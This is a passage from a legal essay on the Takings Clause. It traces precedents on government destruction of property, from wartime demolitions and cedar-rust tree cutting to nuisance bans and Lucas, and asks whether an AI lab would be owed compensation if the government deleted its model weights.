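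In his dissent, Douglas contrasted the terminals with public nuisances, which suggests he would have accepted destruction without payment if the property itself had been the source of the danger. An AI lab could therefore use his reasoning to argue for payment if the government deleted its model to keep a foreign army from getting it, but probably not if the government had shown that the model was dangerous in the lab's own hands.

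### What Congress paid for war damage

The companies had no constitutional right to payment, but Congress had already set up a fund for losses like theirs. The Philippine Rehabilitation Act of 1946 created a commission to compensate owners for war damage in the Philippines. The Act covered damage by the enemy and by American forces, expressly including property that American forces had destroyed to keep it from the enemy. Individuals, churches and companies could claim, but enemy aliens and people convicted of collaboration could not. If the War Department was authorized to pay for a loss, the owner could turn to the commission only after the department had declined to pay.

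The Act did not promise full compensation. An owner could claim the property's cash value or the cost of replacing it, whichever was less, and the commission then cut the part above $500 by a quarter. A company with a $1 million loss could receive at most $750,125, and it might receive less, because Congress had authorized only $400 million for all claims and the commission's expenses. The Act also required owners to rebuild where possible before they received the money, because Congress wanted to revive the Philippine economy as well as compensate people. It excluded intangible property, so a similar law today might pay for a lab's servers but not its model weights.

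The commission received 1.25 million claims for a total of about $1.2 billion, according to The Philippine Star's *Private sector 1946-1950* (2019). Nearly a million of them were for $500 or less. On the large claims it paid 52 percent of what the owners had asked for. It finished its work in March 1951, according to the National Archives' *Foreign Affairs*, before either court had ruled on the terminals. In 1962 the U.S. Congress provided more money toward the unpaid balance of the awards.

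This program partly answers Douglas, since it spread some of the loss among American taxpayers. It also resembles the partial compensation that Lee recommends for disasters too large for the government to cover in full. But Congress chose whom to pay and how much, and owners it left out had no constitutional claim to compensation.

### What *Caltex* leaves open

The holding is narrower than some of the language around it. The United States was at war, an enemy army was about to capture the terminals and could have used them, and the US Army destroyed them solely to prevent the enemy from using them. Vinson wrote that no rigid rule separates the losses the government must pay for from those it doesn't have to, and that courts must judge each case on its own facts.

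If American forces destroyed an AI company's data center overseas as enemy troops closed in on it, the case would be very close to *Caltex*, and the company would probably lose a claim for compensation. The government would have a much weaker argument if it wiped a model in California in peacetime because a rival country was trying to catch up in AI. The Court attributed the oil companies' loss to "the fortunes of war," and in the California case there would be no war or invading army.

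Theft by a foreign state is a harder case. If the government deleted a lab's weights because it expected foreign spies to steal them within days, it could argue that the weights, like the terminals, had become a potential weapon. But the oil companies would have lost their terminals to the Japanese anyway, whereas a lab whose weights were copied would still have a working model, although a less valuable one because a competitor now had it too. The lab would therefore lose much more from deletion than from theft. The government might also be able to protect the weights by disconnecting the servers instead, and a court that applied the firebreak cases would ask why it hadn't done so.

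The decision also gives little guidance on sabotage, or on property far from any front. Saboteurs can threaten a factory without any prospect of capturing it, and guards may be enough to stop them. The Congressional Research Service (2001) found that in wartime cases from inside the United States, courts had consistently rejected claims over regulations such as rent controls and the temporary closing of mines, but owners had won when the government physically took or appropriated their property. *Caltex* does not settle how a court should treat property that the government destroys at home without using it.

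### The factory in Sudan

The government relied on *Caltex* again after it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. On August 7, 1998, terrorists linked to Osama bin Laden bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, President Clinton ordered missile strikes on targets in Afghanistan and Sudan. He said the factory was associated with bin Laden's network and was producing an ingredient for nerve gas. Five months earlier, Salah Idris, a Saudi banker born in Sudan, had paid $18 million for shares in the company that owned the factory. He and the company denied any link to al-Qaeda or chemical weapons, and in 2000 they sued the government for $50 million.

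The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2004). The owners had conceded that the government does not have to pay for destroying enemy property. The judges agreed, and thought it would be absurd to make it pay for an enemy tank. The claim therefore depended on whether the President had been wrong about the factory.

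The court refused to consider that question. It held that the Constitution gives the President the power to decide which property abroad belongs to an enemy, so the case raised a political question, which judges may not decide. It could not see how a court would test the intelligence behind the strike, and it worried that commanders would have to defend their choice of targets in court while fighting a war. It also did not want the cost of compensation to make a president hesitate when he believed an attack was imminent. Courts had the same worry about delay in the fire cases, but here it kept the owners from trying to prove their case.

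In *Caltex*, by contrast, the justices examined what the Army had done and decided whether it had to pay. Nobody suggested that the oil companies were helping Japan. The danger was that the Japanese would capture the terminals, and their advance was obvious to anyone in Manila. In *El-Shifa*, the alleged danger was what the factory was already making, and the only evidence was intelligence that the owners disputed and could not test.

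The Federal Circuit nonetheless treated both cases as examples of an "enemy property" doctrine. It traced the doctrine to an 1868 decision about Greytown, a Nicaraguan port that an American warship had destroyed after a dispute over attacks on travelers. Two merchants who had done nothing hostile lost their goods, and the Court of Claims refused to compensate them because they had chosen to keep them in a hostile place. The label suits Greytown better than Pandacan, because the Manila terminals belonged to friendly companies in territory that the Army still held. Vinson never called them enemy property. If the government could turn property into enemy property just by saying that an enemy might use it, the exception would have almost no limit.

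The court said, however, that the government cannot escape the Takings Clause by sending soldiers to do what a civilian agency would have to pay for. It also expressed no opinion on property inside the United States, and suggested that the case might have come out differently if the factory had stood in an American state. The Department of Justice emphasized that the ruling was narrow when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear the owners' appeal, and the Court declined to hear it in 2005, according to the legal database vLex. If a president declared an American lab's servers to be enemy property, the lab could still argue that a court should examine the evidence.

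## Cedar trees cut down to save apple orchards: Miller v. Schoene

In the fire and war cases, the government usually destroyed harmless property because a disaster was hours or days away. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) involved a slower danger. Virginia ordered a family to cut down their cedar trees because cedars harbored a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the state could do this without paying for the trees. Lawyers still cite the decision to show that a legislature may act against property that nobody had previously considered harmful.

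### The fungus and the Cedar Rust Act

Cedar rust spends part of its life on red cedars and part on apple trees. On cedars it forms galls, some as big as golf balls, which do the trees little harm. In spring the galls release billions of spores, which the wind can carry two miles or more. On apple trees, the spores blotch and shrink the fruit and damage the leaves. The infected apple trees then produce different spores, which infect cedars. The rust cannot spread from cedar to cedar or from apple tree to apple tree, so removing either kind of tree from an area breaks the cycle. The fungicides of the time were too costly and unreliable to save commercial orchards, according to *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel 2004), an economist's history of the case.

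After a severe outbreak in 1912, Virginia passed the Cedar Rust Act in 1914. It applied only in counties and districts that adopted it, where ten landowners could ask the state entomologist to inspect an area. If he found that cedars within two miles of an orchard harbored the rust and threatened the apples, he had to order the cedars' owner to cut them down. His order could include healthy cedars, because the Act covered any that "may be" hosts. The owner had fifteen days to appeal to the county's circuit court, and an appeal put the cutting on hold. If an owner ignored the order, the entomologist could have the trees cut down.

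Casper Otto Miller, a physician, lived with his mother and sister near New Market, where about 200 cedars lined their drive and thousands of smaller ones grew across the farm. The family appealed and lost, but the circuit court allowed them $100 for the expense of removal, and they could keep the felled wood. They said that losing the trees would reduce the value of their land by $5,000 to $7,000, more than an average American family earned in two years, but they got nothing for that loss. In *Miller v. State Entomologist*, Burks (1926) wrote for Virginia's highest court that the Act did not pay for scenic value, and that the state was taking nothing from the family and "simply abating a nuisance." One judge dissented on the damages.

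### Stone's argument

Justice Stone, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples wherever they grew close together, because the only practical way to protect the apples was to destroy the cedars within two miles. Doing nothing would have been "none the less a choice," he wrote, because the state would then have let the orchards suffer. He concluded that a state in this position may destroy one class of property to save another that its legislature considers more valuable to the public.

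Stone rejected the objection that Virginia had merely shifted the apple growers' bad luck onto their neighbors. He said the public had a large stake in the orchards, which represented many millions of dollars of investment, employed much of the population, and supported railroads and cold-storage plants, while red cedars had little commercial value. He also rejected a complaint that the Act let ten private citizens condemn someone's trees, because the citizens could only request an inspection. The entomologist made the decision, and a court could review it.

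The Act declared the cedars a public nuisance, and Burks had relied on that label. Stone thought the Court need not decide whether the trees were a nuisance at common law, or whether a statute could make them one. He concluded that Virginia had not denied the owners due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, because the choice was unavoidable and the policy reasonable. By 1928 the same Amendment required states to pay for property they took. Stone noted that the family would receive nothing for the standing trees, but did not explain why the state could refuse to pay.

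Two of his colleagues raised doubts in notes on his drafts, which Fischel found in the Library of Congress. Beside the remark about choice, Justice McReynolds wrote that inaction does not always amount to action. Justice Holmes noted that he had already answered the argument that destruction is not a taking, referring to an old Massachusetts case in which officials killed a horse they wrongly believed had a contagious disease. Holmes had held that they owed the owner compensation because they had taken the horse "as truly as if it were seized to drag an artillery wagon." Both still joined the opinion.

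Stone convincingly defends cutting down the cedars, but he does not explain why Virginia did not have to pay for them. The state could have cut them down and charged the apple growers for the trees' value. Lee makes the same criticism of the fire cases. The greater public value Stone cites also cannot be enough on its own to excuse the government from paying, because a highway is usually worth more to the public than the field it crosses, and the government still has to pay for the field. The decision is easier to defend if it depends on the harm the cedars did to the orchards, which is close to the nuisance question Stone declined to answer.

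### What Fischel found about the growers and the trees

The Act treated cedar owners better than the Supreme Court's opinion suggests. Fischel found that the Virginia State Horticultural Society, most of whose members grew apples, had drafted the Act and proposed a special tax on orchards to help finance it. The House of Delegates passed the bill 88 to 0. Casper Miller, who had offered an amendment that day, voted for it.

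Apple growers cut down most of the cedars themselves, usually after asking their neighbors' permission. In Augusta County, only 26 of 1,150 cases led to an appeal over damages.

The Act also required the courts to determine "the amount of damages, if any," that an owner would suffer. Fischel argues that the growers originally meant to pay people whose cedars had real ornamental value, and courts did award damages in the early years. The growers changed their minds because the prospect of payment encouraged owners to act in ways that increased the damages, a problem known as moral hazard. Most cedars had sprouted wild in pastures and fence rows and were worth more as fence posts than as living trees. Owners who would have been glad to lose them now waited for the growers to cut them and then claimed damages. One farmer who had let growers cut his cedars for nothing regretted it when a neighbor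 collected $25 for trees the neighbor had not particularly valued. In December 1922 the Society resolved to oppose damage payments, and four years later Burks's narrow reading of the Act limited them to incidental harm, such as torn-up sod.

Fischel also disputes the idea that Virginia could just as easily have favored the cedars. Other fungi alternate between wheat and barberry bushes, or between white pines and currants, and in those cases lawmakers had usually protected whichever plant was worth more commercially. The same rule favored cedars on parts of the Great Plains, where farmers valued them as windbreaks and people cut down stray apple trees instead.

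Fischel concludes that the Court decided *Miller* correctly, partly because of what happened in West Virginia. That state had a nearly identical law, but its courts did compensate owners for lost property value. In one case, an estate sought $15,000 for about 60,000 cedars on a farm. After a six-day trial, the judge found that the land had lost no value and awarded $416, mostly because the state's crews had not finished clearing the brush. In another case, the owner of a riverfront house lot claimed $7,500 and received $250 for the lot's lost value and about $36 for cleanup. Fischel infers that deciding such claims would have cost more than the claims were worth.

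This is a good reason not to pay for wild cedars in a pasture, but a weaker one not to pay the Millers, whose trees were the kind the growers had once been willing to pay for. The West Virginia judge managed to distinguish between the farm and the house lot. The argument would also do little to help a government that destroyed an AI model worth billions of dollars, because a trial would cost very little compared with the owner's loss.

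### Whether the growers should have bought out the cedar owners

The economists Warren Samuels and James Buchanan debated the case in the early 1970s, and *Whose State and Whose Economy*, by Petach, reconstructs their exchange. Samuels used the case to argue that a government cannot stay neutral when two people's property is in conflict. Since the cedars and the apples could not safely grow side by side, he reasoned, the law would favor one group of owners whatever the legislature did. He wanted to know which group would manage to use the government for its own ends, which in Virginia was the apple growers.

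Buchanan (1972), in *Politics, Property, and the Law*, replied that Samuels had turned to the state too quickly. If the cedar owners had a secure right to their trees, and the growers valued the apples more than the owners valued the cedars, the growers could have bought the owners out. If too many people were involved for private deals, the legislature could have taxed the growers to compensate the cedar owners.

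Such a tax would also have tested whether the cutting was worthwhile. Suppose felling a grove would save $500 worth of apples but destroy trees worth $800 to their owner. Growers would want the grove cut if they paid nothing, but not if they had to pay the owner $800.

Buchanan did not conclude that the Constitution required payment. He thought the justices should have asked only whether the legislature had made its decision in a constitutional way, and should not have compared the value of apples and cedars. He acknowledged that cedar owners and apple growers might both have accepted majority rule in advance, knowing they would sometimes lose.

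Samuels answered that he was describing how governments behave, while Buchanan was recommending how they should. He also thought that Buchanan's approach protected whatever rights people already had, even though they had often gained those rights through earlier struggles for power. This criticism is fair, because Buchanan's bargain assumes that the cedar owner has a right to keep the tree. If the grower instead had a right to an orchard free of spores, the cedar owner would have to pay the grower. Someone has to decide who holds the right before any bargaining can start, and in a takings case courts use background principles to decide.

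Neither man had looked into the history. Fischel notes that Buchanan recommended an orchard tax without knowing that Virginia had one. But the tax only partly met Buchanan's test, because after 1926 the growers paid for the labor and the damage to fields but not for the value of the standing trees. In the example above, the growers would have had the $800 grove cut if the work cost less than $500.

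Even a duty to pay does not always prevent wasteful cutting. In 1929, West Virginia's crews cut down cedars in Shepherdstown, on the Potomac River, although cedars across the river in Maryland, which had no cedar-cutting law, could still infect the orchards.

### Florida's citrus trees

Seven decades after *Miller*, thousands of Florida homeowners won compensation for healthy trees the state had destroyed to control citrus canker, a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and can make it drop early. In 2000 the state began destroying every citrus tree within 1,900 feet of an infected one, including trees in people's yards.

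The state's best precedent was *Polk*, a 1990 case in which the Florida Supreme Court denied payment to a commercial nursery for healthy trees within 125 feet of a diseased one. Lindsey (2020) explains in *Lopez-Brignoni v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* why *Polk* did not defeat the homeowners' claims. The legislature had promised them $55 a tree, which the Florida Supreme Court held in 2004 was a minimum that courts could exceed. In 2005 the court held that *Polk* did not apply to homeowners whom the legislature had already decided to compensate. A trial judge in Miami-Dade County still ruled against 97,302 homeowners, partly on the ground that exposed trees were a public nuisance. Lindsey and two colleagues reversed that ruling and sent the case back for a jury to decide how much the state owed.

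Another appeals court had relied more directly on the Constitution. *Florida Court of Appeal* (2010) recounts that this court said destroying healthy private trees in Broward County "could hardly be more definitively a taking," and upheld a verdict of $11 million for more than 100,000 trees, or roughly $110 a tree. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*, the trial judge had let the state present evidence that the healthy trees would inevitably have caught canker. The homeowners' lawyer objected that compensation should reflect a tree's value when the state took it, without speculation about its future. Governments make an argument similar to the state's about houses in the path of a fire, which they say would have burned anyway.

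Homeowners in Orange County did better in a 2014 trial, which valued each tree at $344. Interest and fees raised the payment to $700. According to Schneider's *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed*, about 18,000 owners were due more than $42 million in total.

Some owners then struggled to collect. The governor vetoed money for final judgments that the state no longer disputed, and a Florida Supreme Court justice complained that the owners had faced "a legal obstacle course" (WGCU, 2017). The next year's budget provided about $52 million for 84,000 homeowners in Broward and Palm Beach counties (Citrus Industry, *Homeowners receive compensation 17 year canker battle*, 2018). That same month, a Lee County judge ordered the state to pay nearly 12,000 households immediately (WUSF, 2018).

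Florida and Virginia both destroyed healthy trees, but the owners fared very differently. The danger was less certain in Florida, because an orange tree 1,900 feet from an infected one might never have caught canker, while every red cedar near an orchard was a natural host for the rust. The wording of the statutes probably mattered more. Florida's legislature had clearly promised to pay for the trees, and the state's Supreme Court relied on that promise when it set *Polk* aside. An owner without such a statute could still cite the Broward decision, but would have a harder case.

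### Payment for destroyed livestock and poultry

Congress has also chosen to pay owners for dangerous property that the government destroys. Under the Animal Health Protection Act of 2002, the U.S. Department of Agriculture can order livestock and poultry destroyed to control disease, and it pays the owners an indemnity. Courts might well not require payment for a flock that already has bird flu, since the birds are dangerous and may have little value left.

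The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the program. According to APHIS's *Producer Indemnity and Compensation*, the program covers animals that the agency classifies as affected, suspect or exposed, so a farmer can be paid for birds that never fell ill. The agency sets standard values for each kind of animal and updates them yearly from market data. It also helps pay for killing and disposing of a flock, and a poultry farmer may choose a flat rate per bird for this work.

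One reason to pay farmers is that predictable compensation encourages early reporting, as APHIS said when it published its 2026 values. A farmer who expects to lose a flock and receive nothing has a reason not to report the first sick birds. An AI lab that found a dangerous ability in its own model would have a similar reason to hide it if the lab expected the government to delete the model without compensation.

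The program has its own moral hazard problem. RRFN's *USDA tightens bird flu relief with new biosecurity rules* (2024) reports that $365 million of $1.1 billion in bird flu indemnities went to 67 operations that had suffered more than one outbreak. In December 2024, the department responded with an interim rule requiring commercial farms that have had bird flu to pass an audit of their disease precautions before they restock or receive another payment. Farms that ignore the auditors' recommendations lose future payments for the same outbreak, according to WLJ's *USDA announces HPAI indemnity program* (2025).

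The department still pays farmers but expects them to take precautions in return. This addresses moral hazard better than the approach of Virginia's growers, who tried to end the payments altogether, which also hurt owners like the Millers.

### Source of the danger, carrier of it, or merely worth less

It helps to ask whether dangerous property is itself the source of the danger, carries a danger that comes from elsewhere, or is merely worth less than what it threatens. A barn full of unstable explosives is a source. A cedar is a carrier, because it is harmless until the rust reaches it, and the rust needs apple trees to complete its life cycle. A new factory that would ruin an older one just by selling better goods neither contains nor spreads a hazard, so a state that demolished it to protect the older business would be relying only on a judgment about which was worth more.

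The government has a stronger case for refusing to pay when the property it destroys is the source of the danger than when it argues only that the property it saves is worth more. Justice Stone wrote as if the difference in value were enough, but the cedars in *Miller* were spreading a disease. An AI lab could therefore argue that the case covers only property that is itself the source of the danger.

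A model that broke into computer systems without being told to would itself be the source of danger, while one that behaved well until criminals misused it would be more like a cedar. In the second case, the lab could ask whether blocking the criminals would work as well as deleting the model. The answer might change over time. Stone relied on the lack of any other practical way to save the apples, but by the 1950s better fungicides had made the cutting largely unnecessary. If the government deleted a safe model only to protect an industry that the model threatened to put out of business, it could still quote Stone on public value, but it could not point to a danger like the rust.

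## Breweries, spoiled food and the nuisance exception

In *Miller*, Justice Stone declined to decide whether the cedars were a public nuisance. That question often matters because nuisance abatement is one of the background legal principles under which the government need not pay. For about a century, the Supreme Court mostly let legislatures decide which uses of property were harmful enough to ban without payment. Since 1992, it has required more than the legislature's judgment when a ban leaves land with no economically beneficial use.

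### Breweries and brickyards

In 1877 Peter Mugler spent $10,000 on a brewery in Salina, Kansas. Three years later, Kansas voters amended the state constitution to ban making or selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Mugler kept brewing without a permit after the ban took effect in May 1881, and the state convicted him twice and fined him $100 each time. Both sides agreed that the brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else, so the ban cut its value by at least three-quarters.

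Kansas brewers had some reason to hope for payment. A federal judge named Brewer had held in 1886 that the state could not ban a legal business without compensating its owner, according to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*.

Justice Harlan rejected that view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). He accepted that a state must pay when it permanently floods someone's land to improve a river, because it has devoted the land to public use. But Kansas had only forbidden a use that its legislature considered harmful, and Mugler could still sell the building or use it for something lawful. Here, Harlan wrote, "a nuisance only is abated," whereas eminent domain takes "unoffending property" from an innocent owner.

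Brewing had been legal when Mugler built his brewery, but Harlan wrote that this did not protect him because Kansas had never promised to leave its laws unchanged. He cited an earlier case in which the village of Hyde Park could act against a fertilizer company near Chicago once its plant was making the neighbors ill, even though the company's charter expressly allowed the plant. He also cited a Kentucky law against selling oils that ignited below 130 degrees Fahrenheit, which the state could enforce even if the seller's oil had a federal patent. By the same reasoning, neither a government license nor intellectual property rights would by themselves protect an AI model from a later safety law.

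Harlan still required judges to look past "mere pretences" and strike down any supposed safety law that had no real connection to safety. They also had to check the facts of each case. In a companion case, Kansas asked a court to close a brewery in Atchison County under a law that let officers destroy the liquor, bottles and glasses they found there. The legislature had already declared illegal breweries a nuisance, but a court still had to find that this brewery had operated illegally since the ban.

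The Supreme Court allowed a larger loss in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915). Hadacheck had bought eight acres of fine clay outside Los Angeles in 1902 and made bricks there. The city grew, annexed the area and banned brickmaking there because neighbors complained of soot and fumes. Hadacheck valued the land at about $800,000 for brickmaking and at most $60,000 for anything else, a loss of at least 92.5 percent. Justice McKenna wrote that protecting him because he was there first would "fix a city forever in its primitive conditions."

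The ordinance still let Hadacheck dig up the clay and haul it elsewhere to make bricks, although he said the hauling would cost too much. McKenna left open whether the city could have banned the digging as well. He also conceded that a milder measure might have been enough, but said the Court had no way of knowing and would trust the city's good faith.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

A ban like the one in Kansas gives an owner time to argue in court, but officials who think food is poisonous may want to destroy it the same day. On October 2, 1906, Chicago health officials told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food immediately. The company refused, insisting that the poultry was sound and would keep for another three months. The officials then stopped all goods from entering or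 leaving the company's warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of food on an average day.

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may destroy dangerous food without first giving the owner a hearing. Justice Peckham reasoned that rotten food kept for sale is itself a nuisance. He added that if inspectors had to wait for a hearing, someone would have to guard the poultry in this case until then, and the guard might fail. Justice Brewer, who had sided with the Kansas brewers before joining the Court, dissented without giving reasons.

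The owner can sue the inspectors afterward for the value of the food, and the inspectors win only if they prove to a jury that it was bad. Peckham took this rule partly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawton v. Steele*, in which an officer had destroyed illegal fishing nets. The Court listed other things that states could destroy, such as diseased cattle and houses in danger of collapse, but the officer still had to justify destroying the nets. Peckham also relied on the Massachusetts case about the horse that officials killed by mistake, in which Holmes held that officials act "at their peril" when there is no compensation scheme.

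The company therefore bore the whole loss if the poultry was bad, but the officials had to pay if it was sound, even if they had made an honest and reasonable mistake. This rule is stricter on officials than the reasonableness test that courts now use for wildfires. The difference makes sense because the fire justifies a firebreak, whereas the only reason to destroy the poultry was its condition.

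Owners still carry some of the risk in practice. The company complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was wholesome. Peckham thought owners were protected enough because the officials would bear the burden of proof, but an owner must find the money to sue and then wait for a verdict.

Owners suing over a federal mistake may be worse off than the company was. Merrill points out that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for wrongs by its employees, excludes claims about employees who were carrying out a statute or exercising discretion. He adds that owners would rarely win if they sued for a taking instead. If federal agents deleted a harmless model by mistake, the lab might therefore lack the remedy the Court relied on in 1908 when it allowed destruction before a hearing.

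Peckham's argument about guarding the poultry is also weaker for AI models. Weights do not rot, and a judge could order a lab to disconnect its servers and deposit a sealed copy of the weights with the court while both sides gathered evidence. The sealed copy would also preserve the weights as evidence. The government could reply that someone might steal or hide another copy in the meantime, and how likely that was would depend on the lab's security.

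The case also doesn't support closing a whole business. Peckham wrote that shutting the warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible," although Merrill describes the case as upholding the order that shut it. The company chose not to press its objection to the shutdown, because it wanted a ruling on whether officials could destroy food before a hearing. A law that let officials delete one dangerous model would not necessarily let them close the lab that made it.

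### How *Lucas* narrowed the older cases

By the late twentieth century, a state could cite *Mugler*, *Hadacheck* and *Miller* to argue that it never had to pay for preventing harm. South Carolina made this argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had bought two beachfront lots in 1986, one for $475,000, to build houses on. In 1988 the state barred him from building anything except small structures such as walkways and decks. A trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless, but the state's highest court denied him payment because he had not disputed the legislature's finding that building on the dunes harmed the public.

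The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Scalia wrote that a legislature can describe nearly any restriction as either preventing a harm or providing a benefit. South Carolina could say it was protecting the coast from Lucas's houses or using his land to create a nature preserve. If the right wording were enough to avoid payment, he wrote, the test would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff." He also noted that no owner in the older cases had alleged that a regulation destroyed all the value of the land.

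The government can impose a total ban without paying only if existing law already barred the use, so a court has to ask whether neighbors or the state could have obtained the same result by suing the owner. The court considers how much harm the use would do, how valuable it is to society, how well it suits the place, and how easily the owner, the government or the neighbors could avoid the harm. If similar owners have long done the same thing, or may still do it, the use was probably lawful.

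New knowledge can change that conclusion. Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant whose owner learns it sits on an earthquake fault. The government could order the owner to remove the plant and pay nothing, because running a reactor there had been unlawful all along, even though nobody knew it. This is probably the best example for a government to cite if it discovers a dangerous ability in a model already in use. But geologists can locate a fault, whereas experts may disagree about what a model can do and whether anyone will use it to cause harm.

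Justice Blackmun, dissenting, objected that the brewery in *Mugler* had not been a nuisance at common law, and that the brickyard and the cedars had also been lawful until legislatures acted. He doubted that judges would find firmer answers in nuisance law than legislators had, and cited a leading treatise's complaint that courts had applied the word "nuisance" to everything from "an alarming advertisement to a cockroach baked in a pie." Scalia admitted that judges have some leeway, but thought they have much less than a legislature that can write its own justification for not paying, because judges must apply precedents in an objectively reasonable way.

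Blackmun was right about the old cases. If prohibition had made Mugler's land worthless, Kansas would have struggled to show that its courts could have closed an ordinary brewery before the ban. But the land kept a quarter of its value, so the rule in *Lucas* would not have applied. *Mugler* and *Hadacheck* therefore still help a government that restricts property without destroying all its value. Scalia suggested that a general criminal ban like the one in Kansas might never require payment, because such a ban is not aimed at land.

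The test is also less predictable than the phrase "background principles" implies. Blumm (2005) notes in *Background Principles as Categorical Takings Defenses* that the exception was meant to be clear-cut, yet its nuisance branch is, oddly, a balancing test. Justice Kennedy, who agreed only with the result in *Lucas*, thought nuisance law was too narrow for a complex society. He would have asked what owners could reasonably expect in light of the whole legal tradition.

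Two passages in *Lucas* matter for property other than land. One is the warning about movable goods, which *Horne* later did not overturn. Scalia applied it at least to goods whose only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale, and he cited a ban on selling eagle feathers. An AI lab could answer that it doesn't sell its models but keeps the weights, charges customers for access and uses the models in its own research. The government would say that charging for access is also commerce. The passage is about regulation, so it gives less support to officials who physically destroy the weights.

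The other passage is footnote 16, where Scalia quoted *Bowditch* on fires. The footnote covers "real and personal property" and includes destruction "to forestall other grave threats" to lives and property. These words extend the old firebreak rule beyond fires and buildings, and they do not require the property to be a nuisance. Government lawyers would surely quote them if officials had deleted a model during an attack. The quotation would be much less useful if officials had spent six months debating the deletion, because the danger would then be hard to describe as an emergency.

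### What a government would have to prove about an AI model

Suppose California asked a court to declare a model a public nuisance and order the lab to delete it, because someone might use it to cause a catastrophe. The state would have to show an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety, but it would not have to wait for the catastrophe. Harlan wrote in *Mugler* that courts can stop a threatened nuisance before it does irreparable harm, but should do so only on clear and satisfactory evidence.

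That standard is hard to meet when the harm is unlikely but enormous. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, and a court that accepted the 1 percent estimate might well find the risk unreasonable whatever the model's benefits. But the lab's experts might put the chance at one in a million, or one expected death. The case would depend on which estimate the court believed. If there was little evidence for either, the lab should win, because the state has to prove its case.

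California would also have to show that the danger came from the model. That would be harder if criminals had misused the model than if it had acted without instructions. The lab would blame the criminals and argue that they could have got the same help elsewhere. If other equally capable models are freely available, deleting one may prevent very little harm.

Evidence that AI in general is dangerous would not show that a particular lab's model is a nuisance. Under *Lucas*, letting similar owners continue an activity suggests that the law never forbade it, so a lab that received the only order would object that its competitors had received none. In *Hadacheck*, however, McKenna wrote that the city could lawfully ban one brickyard before banning the others. The state would do best to show what set the model apart, such as a test that it failed and rival models passed. The state could also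 ban every model with the same ability, which would remove the complaint about unequal treatment and make its law more like the Kansas ban.

A court would then have to weigh the model's benefits. Other brickyards could supply the same bricks if one closed, but a leading model might have hundreds of millions of users and be speeding up medical research. The more valuable the model, the more harm the state would have to prove. The court would also ask how easily the lab could avoid the harm, for example by blocking certain requests, checking who its customers are or keeping the model off the internet.

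Justice Souter, who thought the Court should not have decided *Lucas*, wrote in that case that nuisance law concerns what people do on their property, not the character of the property, and that its remedies usually leave the owner with other reasonable uses. He found it hard to imagine property that could be used only to create a nuisance. A court that disapproved of how a lab was running its model would therefore be more likely to order changes than deletion. To justify deletion, the state would have to show that no version of the model was safe to run, or that the weights were dangerous even in storage because the lab could not protect them from theft.

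### Why the federal government has a harder case

A state that proved all this could rely on its own nuisance law and police power. The federal government has no general police power, and nuisance law is mostly state law. In *Mugler*, Harlan quoted an earlier justice who described the police power as "exclusively in the States." Congress could probably still regulate AI labs under its power over interstate commerce, since they sell to customers across the country. But even if Congress can pass such a law, the government might still have to pay for what it destroys under it.

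If federal officials deleted a model in California, the government could try to rely on state nuisance law by arguing that a California court would have ordered the same thing. This fits the reasoning in *Lucas*, where the test is whether the ban goes further than existing law and does not seem to depend on who enforces the ban. It would be difficult in practice, because the Court of Federal Claims would have to decide a California nuisance case that nobody had brought, perhaps after the main evidence had been deleted.

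The government could instead argue that a federal safety statute is itself a background principle. Scalia referred to "the State's law of property and nuisance," which seems to exclude federal statutes. He also wrote that a government cannot impose so severe a limit through new legislation without paying. Blackmun understood the majority to mean only judge-made law, and complained that legislatures had been defining public nuisances since the 1800s.

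Other lawyers read the exception more broadly. Blumm argues that background principles can come from state or federal law, and the Federal Bar Association (2007) published an article making the same argument. *Lucas* offers some support for this view, because Scalia's examples of limits on an owner's title included the federal government's long-standing right to control navigable waters, even where someone owns the land beneath them.

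The Federal Circuit has largely adopted the broader reading. In *Bair v. United States* (2008), farmers in Washington who grew sugar beets held state-law liens on the sugar made from them. A federal statute gave a government lender's lien priority, and when the lender enforced it, the farmers' liens became worthless. The court held that the government had taken nothing, because the farmers' liens had always been subject to the statute. The suppliers in *Armstrong* won on similar facts, but no earlier statute had put the government ahead of them.

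The Federal Circuit denied compensation in two other cases where federal law restricted a business. In *M & J Coal Co. v. United States*, two coal companies received nothing after regulators limited their mining under a 1977 act. In *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States*, the court overturned a $37.3 million award to a company that had wanted to catch mackerel and herring in federal waters, holding that the company had not lost any property right that the Fifth Amendment protects.

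The court used similar reasoning in 2021 when it ruled against owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster. It held that an existing ban on machine guns had already limited the owners' title (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). Judge Wallach agreed with the result but thought it should rest on the police power rather than *Lucas*.

These decisions help the government most with property acquired after the statute passes. If Congress banned models with a certain ability in 2027, a lab that trained one in 2028 would never have had a lawful right to keep it. A lab that trained its model in 2026 could argue that it owned the model free of any such limit, and that the ban was the kind of newly legislated limit Scalia described. For the older model, the government would need to prove a nuisance or an emergency, or persuade a court that the general warning about movable goods was enough.

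Even for later property, the argument has a weakness. If every statute limited the title of everyone who acquired property afterward, Congress could escape the Takings Clause by legislating early enough. The Supreme Court rejected that result for land in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), where it held that a regulation does not become a background principle just because the property changes hands after it passes. The 2028 model differs from land, however, because nobody owned it before the ban. Land existed before the regulation, so an earlier owner may have had a claim that a buyer should be able to take over.

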